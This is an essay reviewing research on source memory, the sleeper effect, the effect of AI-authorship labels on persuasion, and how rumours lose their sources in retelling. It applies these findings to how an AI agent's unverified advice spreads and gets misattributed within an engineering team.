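In *Source memory and collaborative learning* (2026), 128 people read an article and then 18 short texts that supposedly came from three learning partners. In some groups, the partners had high, medium and low knowledge of the topic, while in others all three had medium knowledge. Participants were better at remembering who had said what when the partners' knowledge differed, and they remembered the experts best. A team that considers an agent about as reliable as everyone else may therefore be less likely to remember which advice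 came from the agent.

The German learning researchers found that participants remembered sources better without conflicting information, although they had expected conflict to help. König and colleagues also suggest that conflicting information might have made their readers pay more attention to the source. Given the German result, an argument in a planning meeting about the right timeout might focus people's attention on the number rather than on where it came from.

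The same research group's experiment on memory for a cited source comes closest to testing how people remember the source of information passed on by someone else. It had 84 participants read 21 texts about the Aztec Empire, supposedly summarised by a learning partner. Some texts named a highly credible source, some a less credible one and some none. The researchers described the partner as an expert to some participants and as a novice to others. In a surprise test, participants remembered the highly credible sources best. They remembered the less credible ones no better than they remembered that a text had named no source.

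People remembered the cited source equally well whether or not their partner was an expert, but they learned more of the content from an expert. If this applies at work, colleagues who hear a recommendation from a respected senior engineer would be more likely to remember it, but no more likely to remember that the engineer got it from an agent. And if they regard the agent as a poor source, naming it may do little to help them remember where the recommendation came from. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment covered only one relay by an invented partner and described none of its sources as an AI.

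Forgetting the source also affects how people use advice. *Who Gave You This Bad Advice?* (Höhs, Rebholz and Hütter, 2024) reports three experiments with 1,127 people, who received advice from a better and a worse advisor before making their own estimates. In one example, a doctor and a lawyer each estimated how long doctors spend writing prescriptions. People who better remembered who had said what relied more on the better advisor and less on the worse one.

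Höhs and colleagues conclude that people weigh advice when they make their final judgment, rather than when they first hear it. If so, a colleague who was properly sceptical of the agent's post two weeks ago would still need to remember that it came from the agent when changing the setting. However, the effect of source memory was small. On the researchers' scale, people gave the good advisor a baseline weight of .63 and the poor one .43, and each one-unit improvement in source memory changed these weights by only about .02 and .03. The researchers also measured people's memory rather than changing it, so other differences between people could explain part of the link.

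### Whether training helps

In *Memorize the source!*, Ülker and Bodemer tested the simplest remedy, which is to tell people to remember their sources. They studied 112 people who received information from three learning partners. The instructions did not improve source memory overall, but they increased mental load. Earlier research had found that such instructions can work, though people sometimes remember less of the content as a result. Ülker and Bodemer did not find this trade-off, and people who remembered more of the sources also tended to learn more.

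Another approach is to teach people how memory for sources goes wrong. Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues (2025), in *Trained but still tricked*, tested this on false memories of childhood. Participants, mostly Belgian students, first said which of 20 events had happened to them. A week later, the researchers showed them five of the events and told them they had confirmed all five, though they had denied one, such as losing their swimming trunks in a pool. After imagining the events, 18.4% of participants said they believed the denied event had happened or remembered it.

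A day later, half of the participants were taught about false memories and the different sources memories can have, then practised telling those sources apart. In one exercise, they watched a video of a theft, read a witness's account of it, and said which details came from which. The others learned about musical instruments and played Tetris. When everyone rated the childhood events again, 25.5% of the trained group and 25.2% of the other group reported the false event. The results are consistent with a modest benefit, but not with the halving of detailed false reports that the researchers had hoped for.

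Similar instructions had worked in earlier studies that Bücken and colleagues review. In one, researchers used suggestive interviews to give up to 56% of participants false memories or beliefs. After the participants learned about false memories and outside influences on memory, the rate fell to between 15% and 25%. In another, an educational video raised accuracy on misleading details of a mock crime from about 59% to 64%.

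Bücken and colleagues suggest that their training may have failed because participants took the false information to be their own earlier answers, so they had no interviewer or witness to suspect. An engineer who has reworked an agent's idea and now remembers it as their own is in a similar position. The training may also have been too easy or covered too much at once.

False childhood memories differ greatly from advice about a database, because the participants had to decide whether something had happened at all. For a colleague who read the engineer's post, the timing of the training may matter more. Training people after they have read something cannot help them remember a source they never took in, and readers may never have taken in the trivia websites or the note under the nutrition texts.

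An employer could instead train people to expect this kind of forgetting and look for the original post before repeating a recommendation. Searching the team's channel takes seconds and doesn't require anyone to remember the source, but it shows the AI origin only if the engineer mentioned it in the post.

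## The sleeper effect and what AI labels do to belief

A colleague who reads "the agent suggests thirty seconds" may doubt the number because it came from an AI. If they later remember the number but not their reason for doubting it, the advice could influence them more after a month than on the day they read it. This delayed increase in influence would be a sleeper effect. Psychologists call the reason for the initial doubt, such as a distrusted source, a *discounting cue*. They have produced the effect in experiments, but only under narrow conditions that AI labels may often fail to meet.

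### The first experiments

Carl Hovland and his colleagues first noticed the effect while studying films that the US Army showed its soldiers during the Second World War. Soldiers who watched one film had changed their opinions more after nine weeks than after five days, as Kumkale and Albarracín recount in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004). Hovland's team suggested that the soldiers had at first suspected the motives behind the film, then forgotten where its ideas came from.

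Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested this on students in a history course at Yale. Each student read four short articles on current disputes, each with its source named at the end. Two were attributed to sources that most students trusted and two to sources they distrusted. Some students read that an article on atomic submarines came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy. Others read that the same text came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had rated trustworthy. The students gave their opinions before reading, immediately afterward and four weeks later. Sixty-one of them attended all three sessions.

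Hovland and Weiss counted how often students moved toward an article's position and subtracted how often they moved away from it. Immediately after reading, the net shift was 23.0% of cases for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. Over the next four weeks, it fell by 10.7 points to about 12% for trusted sources and rose by 7.4 points to about 14% for distrusted ones. Students who distrusted a source scored as well on the facts as those who trusted theirs, so they had still learned what it said.

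Most of them also remembered the source. Among students who read an article from a distrusted source and did not already share its view, 93% could name the source immediately after reading, and 55% still could four weeks later. The 55% was the lowest figure of any group, and this was the group in which a sleeper effect could occur, so forgetting may have played a part. But since more than half still knew the source, Hovland and Weiss proposed that people can become less likely to connect a message with its source, even when they remember the source. A student might answer "*Pravda*" when asked who wrote the submarine article, yet not think of *Pravda* when asked about submarines. Later researchers called this *dissociation*.

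If people still know the source but no longer think of it, a reminder should bring their doubts back. *"Reinstatement" of the communicator in delayed measurement of opinion change* (Kelman and Hovland, 1953) found that reminding people of the source made them discount the message again.

Hovland and Weiss showed in 1951 that opinions changed differently for trusted and distrusted sources, but they did not test whether the rise for distrusted sources was larger than chance would produce. The gap between two sources can close because the distrusted message gains influence (an *absolute* sleeper effect) or because the trusted message loses influence faster (a *relative* one). After a relative effect, a colleague would give an agent's advice as much weight as an engineer's, but no more than they gave it on first reading. In the advertising experiment by Bell and colleagues, the gap in credibility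 between advertisers and the testing institute narrowed within minutes, but average ratings also fell, so the narrowing alone does not show that people came to believe the advertisers more.

Later researchers often found relative effects but seldom absolute ones. Paulette Gillig and Anthony Greenwald ran seven tests on 656 people in the early 1970s and found only relative effects. A 1973 review concluded that psychologists would do better to assume the sleeper effect did not exist.

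### Why the order of message and cue matters

Charles Gruder and his colleagues revived the idea in 1978 by telling people why they should doubt a message only after they had read it. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) reports 16 computer-controlled experiments, with 478 people, that tested whether this order was essential. Participants read a series of short messages about invented products or policy questions. A product review, for instance, came from either *Consumer Reports* or the manufacturer. The researchers varied whether the source appeared before, with or after the message, and how many other screens participants saw before they gave their opinion.

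Pratkanis and colleagues count five significant sleeper effects in 26 tests, four of them with the cue after the message. This count is generous, because one of those four reached the usual threshold for significance only after the researchers removed three weak messages, and another was a rise followed by a fall. The other three effects were clearer, but the researchers could not repeat any of them.

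The averages are better evidence. When the cue came after the message, opinions rose over time, with an average effect of .065 on a scale where .20 counts as small. When the cue came before or beside the message, the average effect was −.016, indistinguishable from zero. The order therefore seems to matter, but the effect in these short sessions was tiny.

The researchers found a much larger effect when they repeated Gruder's experiment over six weeks. Students read a 1,000-word magazine article against the four-day work week, going through each paragraph twice and underlining its main point. Some also read a note from the editor saying new research had proved the article's conclusion false. The researchers later reached 294 of the 400 students by telephone for what seemed to be an unrelated survey.

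Students who read the note after the article were at first about as opposed to the four-day week as students who had never read the article. Six weeks later, they had moved toward the article's position. Students who read the note first were moderately persuaded right away, and their opinions then moved back slightly. By the time of the call, only 8.4% of the students could correctly recall what the note said.

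This experiment used a single article, and Gruder's team had failed to produce the effect with another one, about a law allowing right turns at red lights. The procedure also differed from how most people read a team channel. Pratkanis and colleagues conclude that the effect appears reliably when people pick out a message's main arguments, learn afterward why they should doubt it, and then immediately rate how trustworthy its author is.

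### Two explanations

Pratkanis and colleagues explain their results by *differential decay*. They treat the message and the cue as two opposing messages that lose influence at different rates. If the two cancel out at first and the cue's influence fades faster, the message's influence emerges. Earlier research had found that when people receive two opposing messages in a row, the influence of the first tends to last longer. That would explain why the cue has to come after the message.

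A cue that comes first also lets people argue with the message as they read, and their objections become part of what they remember about it. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes low source credibility as a possible forewarning that guards people against persuasion.

Under the dissociation account, the message and the cue start out connected in memory and the connection weakens. The main argument against this account is that it gives no obvious reason why the order of message and cue should matter. Pratkanis and colleagues concede that its supporters could explain this by assuming that people separate a late cue from the message more easily. The reminder experiment seems to favour dissociation, since naming the source would repair the connection. But it doesn't rule out decay, because a reminder also presents the cue again and renews its influence.

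Kumkale and Albarracín consider the explanations very similar, since researchers cannot conclusively show whether a memory is gone or only hard to retrieve. Under either explanation, the colleague with the timeout may need a reminder in the meeting to recall a doubt from the day of the post.

The wording of the engineer's post could also matter. "The agent suggests thirty seconds" puts the cue before the advice, while a footer puts it after. If the six-week experiment is a guide, readers would discount advice with a footer more at first, but that discount would be more likely to wear off. The comparison is loose because the editor's note said the article was wrong, which is a far stronger reason for doubt than learning that an AI wrote something.

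### The conditions for a sleeper effect

Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. People who received a discounting cue became more persuaded over time when both the arguments and the cue had a strong initial impact. The increase was larger when the cue came after the message, and when people were more able or motivated to think about the message.

Careful readers are more susceptible because thinking about the arguments helps them remember them, so more of the arguments' influence remains once the cue has faded. An engineer who knows databases and studies the agent's reasoning would be more likely to show a sleeper effect than one who skims the post.

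Three conditions follow from this research: the message has to be persuasive on its own, the cue has to reduce its influence substantially at first, and the cue has to fade while the message still has some influence left. A simple model shows how they fit together. Suppose the message alone would move a reader's opinion by $M$ points and the cue takes away $C$ points. Suppose also that the message's influence halves every $h_m$ weeks and the cue's every $h_c$ weeks. After $t$ weeks, the reader's opinion has moved by

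$$I(t) = M\,2^{-t/h_m} - C\,2^{-t/h_c}.$$

Suppose the message and the cue each shift a reader's opinion by 10 points, in opposite directions, and the message's influence halves every four weeks while the cue's halves every week. At first the two cancel out, and the reader's opinion doesn't move. It has moved about 4.6 points toward the message after two weeks, 4.4 after four and 2.5 after eight, so the sleeper effect is itself temporary.

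For opinion to rise at all, the cue has to lose points faster than the message does at the start:

$$\frac{C}{h_c} > \frac{M}{h_m}.$$

If a label causes no discount, $C$ is zero and the advice can only lose influence. If it causes a small discount, the advice can gain influence later only if the label's influence fades many times faster than the message's, and the gain can never be larger than $C$. Real forgetting may not follow these curves, but the gain still can't exceed the initial discount, because it comes only from that discount fading.

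### Whether AI labels reduce persuasion

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) measured this initial discount in a survey experiment with 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message, written by GPT-4o, in favour of one of four policies that few people hold firm views on, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

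The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Those with an AI label raised it 0.11 points more than those with no label and 1.04 points less than those with a human label. Neither difference was statistically significant. Labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they meant to share it.

Inattention to the label cannot explain this result, because 94.6% of the participants in the AI group believed that an AI had written their message. Many readers do miss a small note about AI, and a label can't raise doubts in readers who don't notice it.

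The data do not rule out a small discount. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the AI label and no label runs from −1.73 to 1.96 points, so the label could plausibly have reduced the message's effect by up to about 1.7 points. Since the message's effect was about 9.7 points, under the model above the label's influence would have to fade more than five times as fast as the message's for support to rise at all. Even then, support could rise by at most 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

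Other labels might have a larger effect. "Expert AI model" is a flattering label, and may not give people a reason to doubt the message. Older participants responded about 3 points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one. Gallegos and colleagues also suggest that factual, logical arguments are convincing whoever makes them, and that people might discount an AI more if it told personal stories. An agent's argument for a thirty-second timeout would resemble the factual messages.

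This result is compatible with the finding that people trust a coworker less for using AI, because a reader can think less of an engineer for asking a chatbot and still find the chatbot's argument convincing. An engineer who hides their use of AI may therefore protect their own reputation without making the advice much more persuasive.

A more recent experiment did find a difference between labels. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the US and the UK who distrusted the COVID-19 vaccine, and analysed data from 554 of them. Each described a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 that they believed. Some then debated it for three rounds with a chatbot they knew was an AI. Others had the same kind of debate but were told their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make this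 believable, the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes. A control group chatted with the AI about the fire service instead.

Participants who knew they were debating an AI lowered their confidence in the theory by about 7 points out of 100. Those who thought they were debating a person lowered theirs by 5.88 points more. The researchers had predicted the opposite, expecting people to feel less threatened by a machine. But participants found the supposed human more neutral, which seemed to explain much of the difference.

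The gap of 0.30 standard deviations is only a little smaller than the usual gap between credible and less credible sources. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a meta-analysis in which the usual gap immediately after reading was 0.35 or 0.42, depending on the statistical method. So in some settings an AI label might produce the real initial discount that the sleeper effect requires.

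This result may not show that people discount advice from AI, though, because Ballot and colleagues had no group that debated the theory without being told who their partner was. The AI label may have weakened the arguments, which would be a discount, or the human label may have strengthened them. They also removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left the more trusting participants in that group, although the two sets of people were similar in age, education and initial belief. An earlier experiment by Esther Boissin and colleagues, using nearly the same method on conspiracy theories in general, found no meaningful difference between the labels. To explain the different results, Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about who is talking when the subject is their health, and that opinions of chatbots have worsened since the earlier experiment.

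Even if the whole 5.88 points were a discount, a sleeper effect might not follow. Participants knew who they were talking to before they heard any arguments, and Pratkanis and colleagues found no reliable sleeper effect with that order.

If coworkers are like the participants in the policy experiment, most would not discount the agent's advice. The advice would then have its full influence when they first read it, and forgetting its origin later would not increase that influence. An employee at Meta apparently ignored the origin in this way, following an agent's wrong answer despite a disclaimer.

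### Disclaimers, advance warnings and debunking

Since a bare label may do little, an organisation might try saying more. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of doing so in two experiments with 1,223 Americans. Participants read a one-sided article, written with ChatGPT, arguing for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. The byline named either ChatGPT or a human author, "Alex Kennedy". After a one-minute word puzzle, participants rated how far they agreed with statements such as the claim that lower taxes for high earners would ultimately benefit all of society. The researchers compared their answers with those of a control group who had not read the misleading article.

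The article influenced people about equally under either byline. The researchers then added different texts to the version credited to ChatGPT, with these results.

| Text added to the article | Position | General trust in AI text | Reliance on the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for AI's strengths | Before | No significant change | No significant change |
| Disclaimer that ChatGPT can make mistakes | After | No significant change | No significant change |
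| Explanation of why AI text can mislead | Before | Lower | No significant change |
| Debunking of the article | After | No significant change | Lower |
| Explanation and debunking | Before and after | Lower | Not distinguishable from the control group |

The disclaimer was the one ChatGPT displayed, which also tells users to check important information. The advance warning was much fuller. In the second experiment, it was 301 words long and explained that AI tools can invent statistics, quotations and studies and attribute them to real or fake experts. The article that followed did this, citing a made-up professor at a made-up conference. After the warning, readers trusted AI text less in general, but they did not rely significantly less on the article.

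Spearing and colleagues suggest that these readers were suspicious but knew too little about economics to see what was wrong. The 77-word debunking gave them that information by noting that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and by outlining criticisms of the theory.

The warning may have worked as well as the debunking. In the second experiment, reliance on the article was somewhat lower after the warning, though chance could explain this, and there was no significant difference between the warning and the debunking. The warning also seems to have added something, since people who received both texts relied on the article less than those who received either one alone.

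A colleague who reads "AI can make mistakes" below a recommended thirty-second timeout is in much the same position as the readers who saw the disclaimer. They know that the number might be wrong but not how to tell. A note saying "This service's slowest queries take forty seconds, so thirty is too short" would give them a reason to reject the number, but someone would have to know about the slow queries to write it. A disclaimer appeals to companies because they can attach it to every answer without knowing which ones are wrong.

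Debunking may also be the remedy most vulnerable to a sleeper effect. Like the editor's note on the four-day week, it comes after the article and substantially reduces its influence, and the four-day-week article regained influence within six weeks. Spearing and colleagues waited one minute, so their experiments don't show whether the effect of debunking would have lasted. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a study of warnings on fake news, raises the same concern about people who see a story marked as disputed and later see it unmarked, perhaps when a friend sends it to them. According to its subtitle, such warnings "help briefly, but bias returns with time".

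A reply in the team's channel that corrects the agent's number is a cue of this kind. Colleagues who read the post and then the correction could later remember the thirty-second figure and forget that it was corrected. Editing the original post would at least keep anyone who looks it up from seeing the wrong number without the correction.

### Weak arguments from a trusted colleague

In the classic sleeper effect, people forget that a good argument came from a source that wasn't credible. *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators* (Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento, 2017) identifies another version in which people forget that a credible source's argument was weak.

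The University of Illinois' *‘Sleeper effect’ accounts for durability of weak messages from credible sources* describes a study in which participants evaluated the campaign of an invented party running for student government. Each participant saw one advertisement with the party's arguments and another describing its candidates. Some received strong arguments from candidates who seemed unreliable, and others received weak arguments from credible candidates. In the second group, the weak arguments held down support at first, but the party became more persuasive over time when participants had concentrated more on the candidates than on the issues.

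In Albarracín's explanation, people gradually transfer their good opinion of the source to the position it supports, while forgetting the details that made the argument unconvincing. She compares this to trying a poor product from a respected brand. Customers may not buy it, but they may later forget its flaws and think of it more favourably.

The same thing could happen to an agent's advice that a respected engineer passes on, though this is an inference from student politics. Suppose the engineer pastes the agent's answer and its weak reasoning, and the team isn't convinced. Weeks later, people may remember that the engineer recommended thirty seconds but forget that the reasons were weak. They would then trust the number more because of the engineer's reputation, although the engineer never worked it out. Colleagues who judge technical questions mainly by who is speaking would be the most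 susceptible.

Readers remember the engineer and may credit the number to the engineer's judgment, so this effect, unlike the classic one, doesn't require anyone to forget a source. An AI label might help even if it doesn't by itself make the advice less persuasive, because readers who know the number came from an agent have less reason to credit it to the engineer. That would depend on whether they think the engineer checked the advice before posting it. The party experiment didn't test this situation, because nobody in it was passing on someone else's arguments.

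### Reminding people of the source

Kelman and Hovland's result suggests reminding people where advice came from when they are about to use it. Hovland and Weiss pointed out that simply attaching a source's name to a statement does this. In the planning meeting, saying "the agent said thirty seconds" instead of "it should be thirty seconds" would remind people that the number came from the agent.

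Hovland and Weiss also noted that some sources are so closely tied to a position that people think of them without a reminder whenever the issue comes up. A colleague who has campaigned for years against long timeouts might be such a source. An agent that answers questions about everything is unlikely to be one, because people wouldn't associate it with timeouts in particular.

A reminder has to name the right source. If the colleague says "the engineer recommended this", listeners may give the number more weight, as we would expect from Albarracín's result. Naming the agent as well would be more accurate, but it would only raise doubts in people who are inclined to doubt an AI's advice. People who find that advice as convincing as anyone else's would benefit more from hearing that nobody has tested the number on this service.

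Drawing attention to sources can also make people less receptive to those they trust. In two of the experiments by Pratkanis and colleagues, people who rated an author's trustworthiness right after reading were at first less persuaded even by authors they rated highly. The researchers suspect that rating the author made people think about being persuaded and therefore resist it. A team that questions the source of every recommendation might likewise become slower to accept good advice from its experienced members.

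None of these AI experiments measured opinions more than a few minutes after people read the message or finished the debate, so they don't show whether the effect of an AI label fades. A delayed test could give engineers the same plausible but wrong answer under an agent's name, a colleague's name or no name, then ask which setting they would choose, once immediately and again a month later. Half of them would be reminded of the source before the second question. A control group that never saw the answer would show how much opinions change on their own. If engineers who saw the agent's name were initially as persuaded as the others who saw the answer, there would be no discount for a reminder to restore.

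## Rumour experiments on how sources change in retelling

A colleague can remind a meeting that a number came from an AI agent only if everyone who passed it on mentioned the agent. Rumour research gives some idea of how often people drop other kinds of source. Altay, Claidière and Mercier (2020), in *It happened to a friend of a friend*, recruited 1,824 people for four studies. Of the participants who passed on a rumour that came with a credible source, nearly two in five left the source out. Every source in these rumours was a person, such as a friend's father in the police, so applying the results to an AI agent's advice is an inference.

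### The credible friend of a friend

*Rumors during organizational change* (Bordia and DiFonzo) defines a rumour as unverified information that circulates among people and is useful to them. An AI agent's untested advice about a timeout fits this definition once people start repeating it.

In March 2020, many Americans received a false message warning that the president would order a two-week national quarantine within days. The writer had supposedly just heard this from military friends who had come out of a briefing. For anyone who got the message from a friend, the supposed source was a friend of a friend, as it is in many false rumours and urban legends. In 1969, people in the French town of Orléans falsely claimed that Jewish shopkeepers were kidnapping young women from fitting rooms. They cited a friend's father who was investigating a case, or a cousin's wife who had nursed a victim.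 Edgar Morin, who studied the rumour, noticed that each new teller removed a link, so the chain never grew beyond two or three links.

Altay and colleagues first tested whether such sources make a rumour more believable. They asked 501 people to imagine a friend telling them, for example, that a bear had escaped from the zoo. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how sure they were that the rumour was true. In a second study, the researchers repeated three of the five versions with 299 other people.

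| Who the friend says told them | Links | First study | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own father, who works at the zoo | 1 | 4.49 | |
| A friend whose father works at the zoo | 2 | 4.11 | 3.68 |
| A friend | 1 | 3.43 | 3.30 |
| A friend of a friend, whose father works at the zoo | 3 | 3.33 | 3.19 |
| A friend of a friend | 2 | 3.28 | |

In the first study, attributing the rumour to a friend with a father at the zoo made it about two-thirds of a point more believable than attributing it to an unspecified friend. In the repeat, the gap was 0.38 points, which could be due to chance. The advantage over the three-link version held up in both studies. Both differences were statistically significant when the researchers pooled the data, so the effect is probably real, though small.

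The speaker's own father was the most convincing source, yet people rarely claim a source like this when they spread rumours. Altay and colleagues suggest that the lie would be too obvious, since friends tend to know where each other's fathers work.

### What people keep and what they drop

In two further studies, participants imagined hearing one of these rumours from a childhood friend while shopping. They then typed what they would say to warn their best friend, who thanked them and asked how they knew.

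An accurate answer would add a link, because the childhood friend is now part of the chain. Someone who heard "a friend, whose father is a cop" would have to say that the policeman is the father of their friend's friend. Few participants did this. In the 694 retellings analysed in the larger study, people who mentioned a credible source usually placed it two links away (163 of 232), and people who mentioned none usually reported one link, such as "a friend" (342 of 462).

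Source shortening therefore doesn't always lose the origin. A participant who says "my friend's father, who's a cop" has left out an intermediary but kept the origin, while one who says "a friend told me" has named only the last speaker and lost the policeman. Participants who reported a single link almost always left out the credible source: of the 107 who had read about one, only six mentioned it.

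The colleague in the planning meeting faces the same choice. "The agent recommends thirty seconds" leaves out the engineer but keeps the origin of the advice, while "the engineer recommends thirty seconds" leaves out the agent and so loses the origin.

Altay and colleagues speculate that people choose what to say by balancing the wish to be convincing against the risk of looking bad if a rumour proves false. Citing a credible source makes them more convincing, but vouching for the rumour more directly increases the risk. Citing a policeman two links away gives them some credibility at little risk. Citing an AI agent may not have the same advantage. In the policy experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, naming an AI did not change how persuasive a message was, and disclosure experiments suggest that people who admit using AI lose some trust. A colleague who wants to sound well informed would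 then do better to name the engineer, although in a team that admires its agent, naming the agent could work better.

Participants left out a credible source in 127 of 348 retellings (36.5%), but added one in only about 3% of the retellings where they could have invented it. One of the 11 who did had read that a friend of a friend had *reported* an infection from supermarket milk, and wrote that a friend of a friend had *caught* it. This may have been careless summarising rather than a lie, but it turned hearsay into first-hand experience. A colleague could do the same by changing "the engineer asked an agent about timeouts" to "the engineer had trouble with timeouts", which sounds like a lesson from a real failure.

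The study doesn't show whether the participants who left out the policeman had forgotten him, because nobody tested their memory of him. They typed their warnings soon after reading the rumour, so they were probably less likely to have forgotten him than they would be after two weeks. They also had a best friend asking how they knew, and the researchers excluded the few who still gave no identifiable source. In a meeting where nobody asks, people may leave out sources more often than the study found.

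### From one retelling to many

Each participant retold a rumour once. Altay and colleagues used *evolutionary causal matrices* to project what would happen over many retellings. For each version of a rumour that people receive, such a matrix lists how often they pass on each possible version. The researchers then assumed that each later group of people would behave in the same way.

Their matrix tracks both the number of links and the credible source, but a smaller one that tracks only the source shows how the method works. With the rates from the larger study, it is

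| | Passed on with a credible source | Passed on without one |
|---|---|---|
| Received with a credible source | 0.635 | 0.365 |
| Received without one | 0.031 | 0.969 |

Let $c_n$ be the share of rumours that still have a credible source after $n$ retellings. The next share is made up of the sources that people keep and the ones they invent:

$$c_{n+1} = 0.635\,c_n + 0.031\,(1-c_n).$$

If every rumour starts with a credible source, 63.5% have one after the first retelling, 41% after the second, 28% after the third and 15% after the fifth. The share stops falling when people invent as many sources as they lose:

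$$0.365\,c = 0.031\,(1-c), \quad \text{so} \quad c \approx 0.08.$$

The starting point makes no difference to this result. Even if no rumour began with a credible source, the share with one would slowly rise to the same 8%. Most rumours end up attributed to a generic friend because people drop a credible source about twelve times as readily as they invent one. In the researchers' fuller model, about 80% of rumours end up with a single link and no credible source.

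The projection assumes that the tenth teller behaves like the first, and that each person hears the rumour from one person and tells one other. It also leaves out people who keep the rumour to themselves. The single line of tellers is the least realistic assumption, since people often hear a rumour several times.

The fourth study was a computer simulation that relaxed it. Each of 1,000 simulated people heard the rumour from between one and four members of the previous generation. Whenever one of those credited it to a credible friend of a friend, the listener had a 45% chance of adopting that attribution, which is the rate in the two retelling studies. If $x_n$ is the share of people who use the attribution and everyone hears from $k$ others, then on average

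$$x_{n+1} = 1-(1-0.45\,x_n)^k.$$

The simulation started with 20% of people using the attribution. When each person hears from one other, the share falls to 9%, then 4%, and eventually to zero. While the attribution is rare, its share grows by a factor of about $0.45k$ per generation, where $k$ is the number of people each person hears from, so it survives only if $0.45k$ is greater than 1. Two sources are therefore not quite enough, but with three the share settles at about 64%.

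As people repeat a rumour, they keep attributing it to a credible-sounding source, but the attribution becomes inaccurate. After ten retellings, the speaker is many people removed from the policeman cited as the source, but still describes him as a friend's father.

People would probably need to hear advice far more often for an agent's name to survive retelling. In the nutrition experiment by König and colleagues, at most one in eight of the readers who could name ChatGPT as the author mentioned AI when they wrote to a friend. At that rate, each person would have to hear the advice from at least eight others for the agent's name to last, and few teams discuss a timeout that often. The comparison is rough because the best friend in the rumour studies asked how the person knew, while nobody asked these readers.

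### Soldiers and coworkers

Field studies describe rumours much more favourably. Caplow (1947), in *Rumors in War*, described how American soldiers in the South Pacific passed on news during the Second World War. According to Shibutani's encyclopedia entry *Rumor*, many of their reports became more accurate as they spread. The soldiers were in danger and had good reason to check what they heard. They discarded details that officials denied. Most reports travelled along a few established routes, and soldiers stopped relying on people who had proved unreliable.

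Rumours at work also seem to be mostly true. Keith Davis, a management professor who had studied office and factory rumours for 20 years, told Time that "well over three-fourths" of them were accurate. Nicholas DiFonzo and Prashant Bordia reported a higher figure in their book *Rumor Psychology*. Rochester Institute of Technology's *The Truth about Rumors and Why We Believe Them* summarises it as most workplace rumours being 95% accurate, which could mean that 95% of rumours were true or that a typical rumour got 95% of its details right. The figure comes from employees and public relations professionals describing rumours they remembered, and people may remember a rumour better if it came true. The exact percentage is therefore hard to rely on, but the findings on soldiers and Davis's research also suggest that most rumours are true.

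Altay and colleagues attribute much of the difference between accurate and inaccurate rumours to their sources. Accurate rumours tend to circulate among people who know each other and to name their source, as in "John told me that Mary was going to be sacked". Listeners can consider whether John would know, and can blame him if he is wrong, so John has a reason to be careful. They can do neither when a rumour is attributed to "everybody" or an untraceable friend of a friend.

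Bordia and DiFonzo add that employees are good at finding out the truth when they want it and can get it. In a survey at an Australian hospital that was reorganising and moving to a new building, 776 employees described the last rumour they had heard. Nearly half of the rumours were about effects on their own jobs, such as layoffs or worse career prospects. Employees care a great deal about such rumours and eventually learn whether they were true. Coworkers who keep exchanging rumours also have reputations to protect, so they are unlikely to repeat what they don't believe.

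### Which pattern fits AI advice

An agent's advice circulates in the kind of group where rumours tend to be accurate, because the engineer and the colleague know each other and each has a reputation to lose. But several of the other conditions for accuracy are missing.

Most importantly, a person who spreads rumours has something at stake. If John spreads false stories about layoffs, people stop believing him and he stops hearing the news. A team can stop using an agent that gives bad advice, but only if it knows which advice came from the agent. If colleagues credit the agent's figure of thirty seconds to the engineer and it causes an outage, they will trust the engineer less and the agent as much as before. If they sorted tellers as Caplow's soldiers did, they would then exclude the engineer rather than the agent.

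People also care less about timeouts than about losing their jobs, so they may enter a thirty-second timeout on a colleague's word when they would ask around about a rumour that their department is closing. A poor setting may then go uncorrected for months, because it can work until a slow query exposes it. Bordia and DiFonzo observe that people who are trying to establish the facts tend to add phrases such as "I am not sure about this", while people with other motives may present a rumour as fact. The colleague who said "it should be thirty seconds" did the latter, even if only to get through the meeting.

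Numbers may be especially prone to distortion. Caplow found that soldiers' rumours generally stayed accurate but were distorted where they contained numerical statements. A written post preserves the figure better than word of mouth, but someone repeating it in a meeting can easily turn "thirty seconds for this database" into "thirty seconds for databases", which keeps the number but drops the condition that made it right.

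AI advice at work seems to spread through a trustworthy network even though its origin can't be traced. This could make it riskier than an urban legend, because colleagues have learned from experience that what they hear from each other is usually true.

Soldiers' reports also improved because the soldiers heard them repeatedly and could compare versions. Agreement between versions is good evidence if they come from different witnesses. When everyone is repeating one agent's answer, whether they heard it from people or through other AI agents, comparing versions can reveal a copying error but not a mistake in the original answer.

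### Counting one answer twice

Suppose a team asks an AI a yes-or-no question, with no reason beforehand to favour either answer. The AI answers such questions correctly 70% of the time, and it answers yes. Two colleagues read this and each tell a manager that the answer is yes, without mentioning the AI.

If the manager thinks that each colleague reached the answer independently and is right 70% of the time, the manager should compare two possibilities. Both colleagues would be right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both would be wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Since they agree, one of these must have happened, and the probability that they are right is

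$$\frac{0.49}{0.49+0.09} \approx 0.84.$$

But the colleagues made no judgments of their own, so both are wrong whenever the AI is wrong, and the correct figure is still 70%. If a third colleague repeated the answer, the manager's mistaken estimate would rise to about 93%, while the correct figure would stay at 70%.

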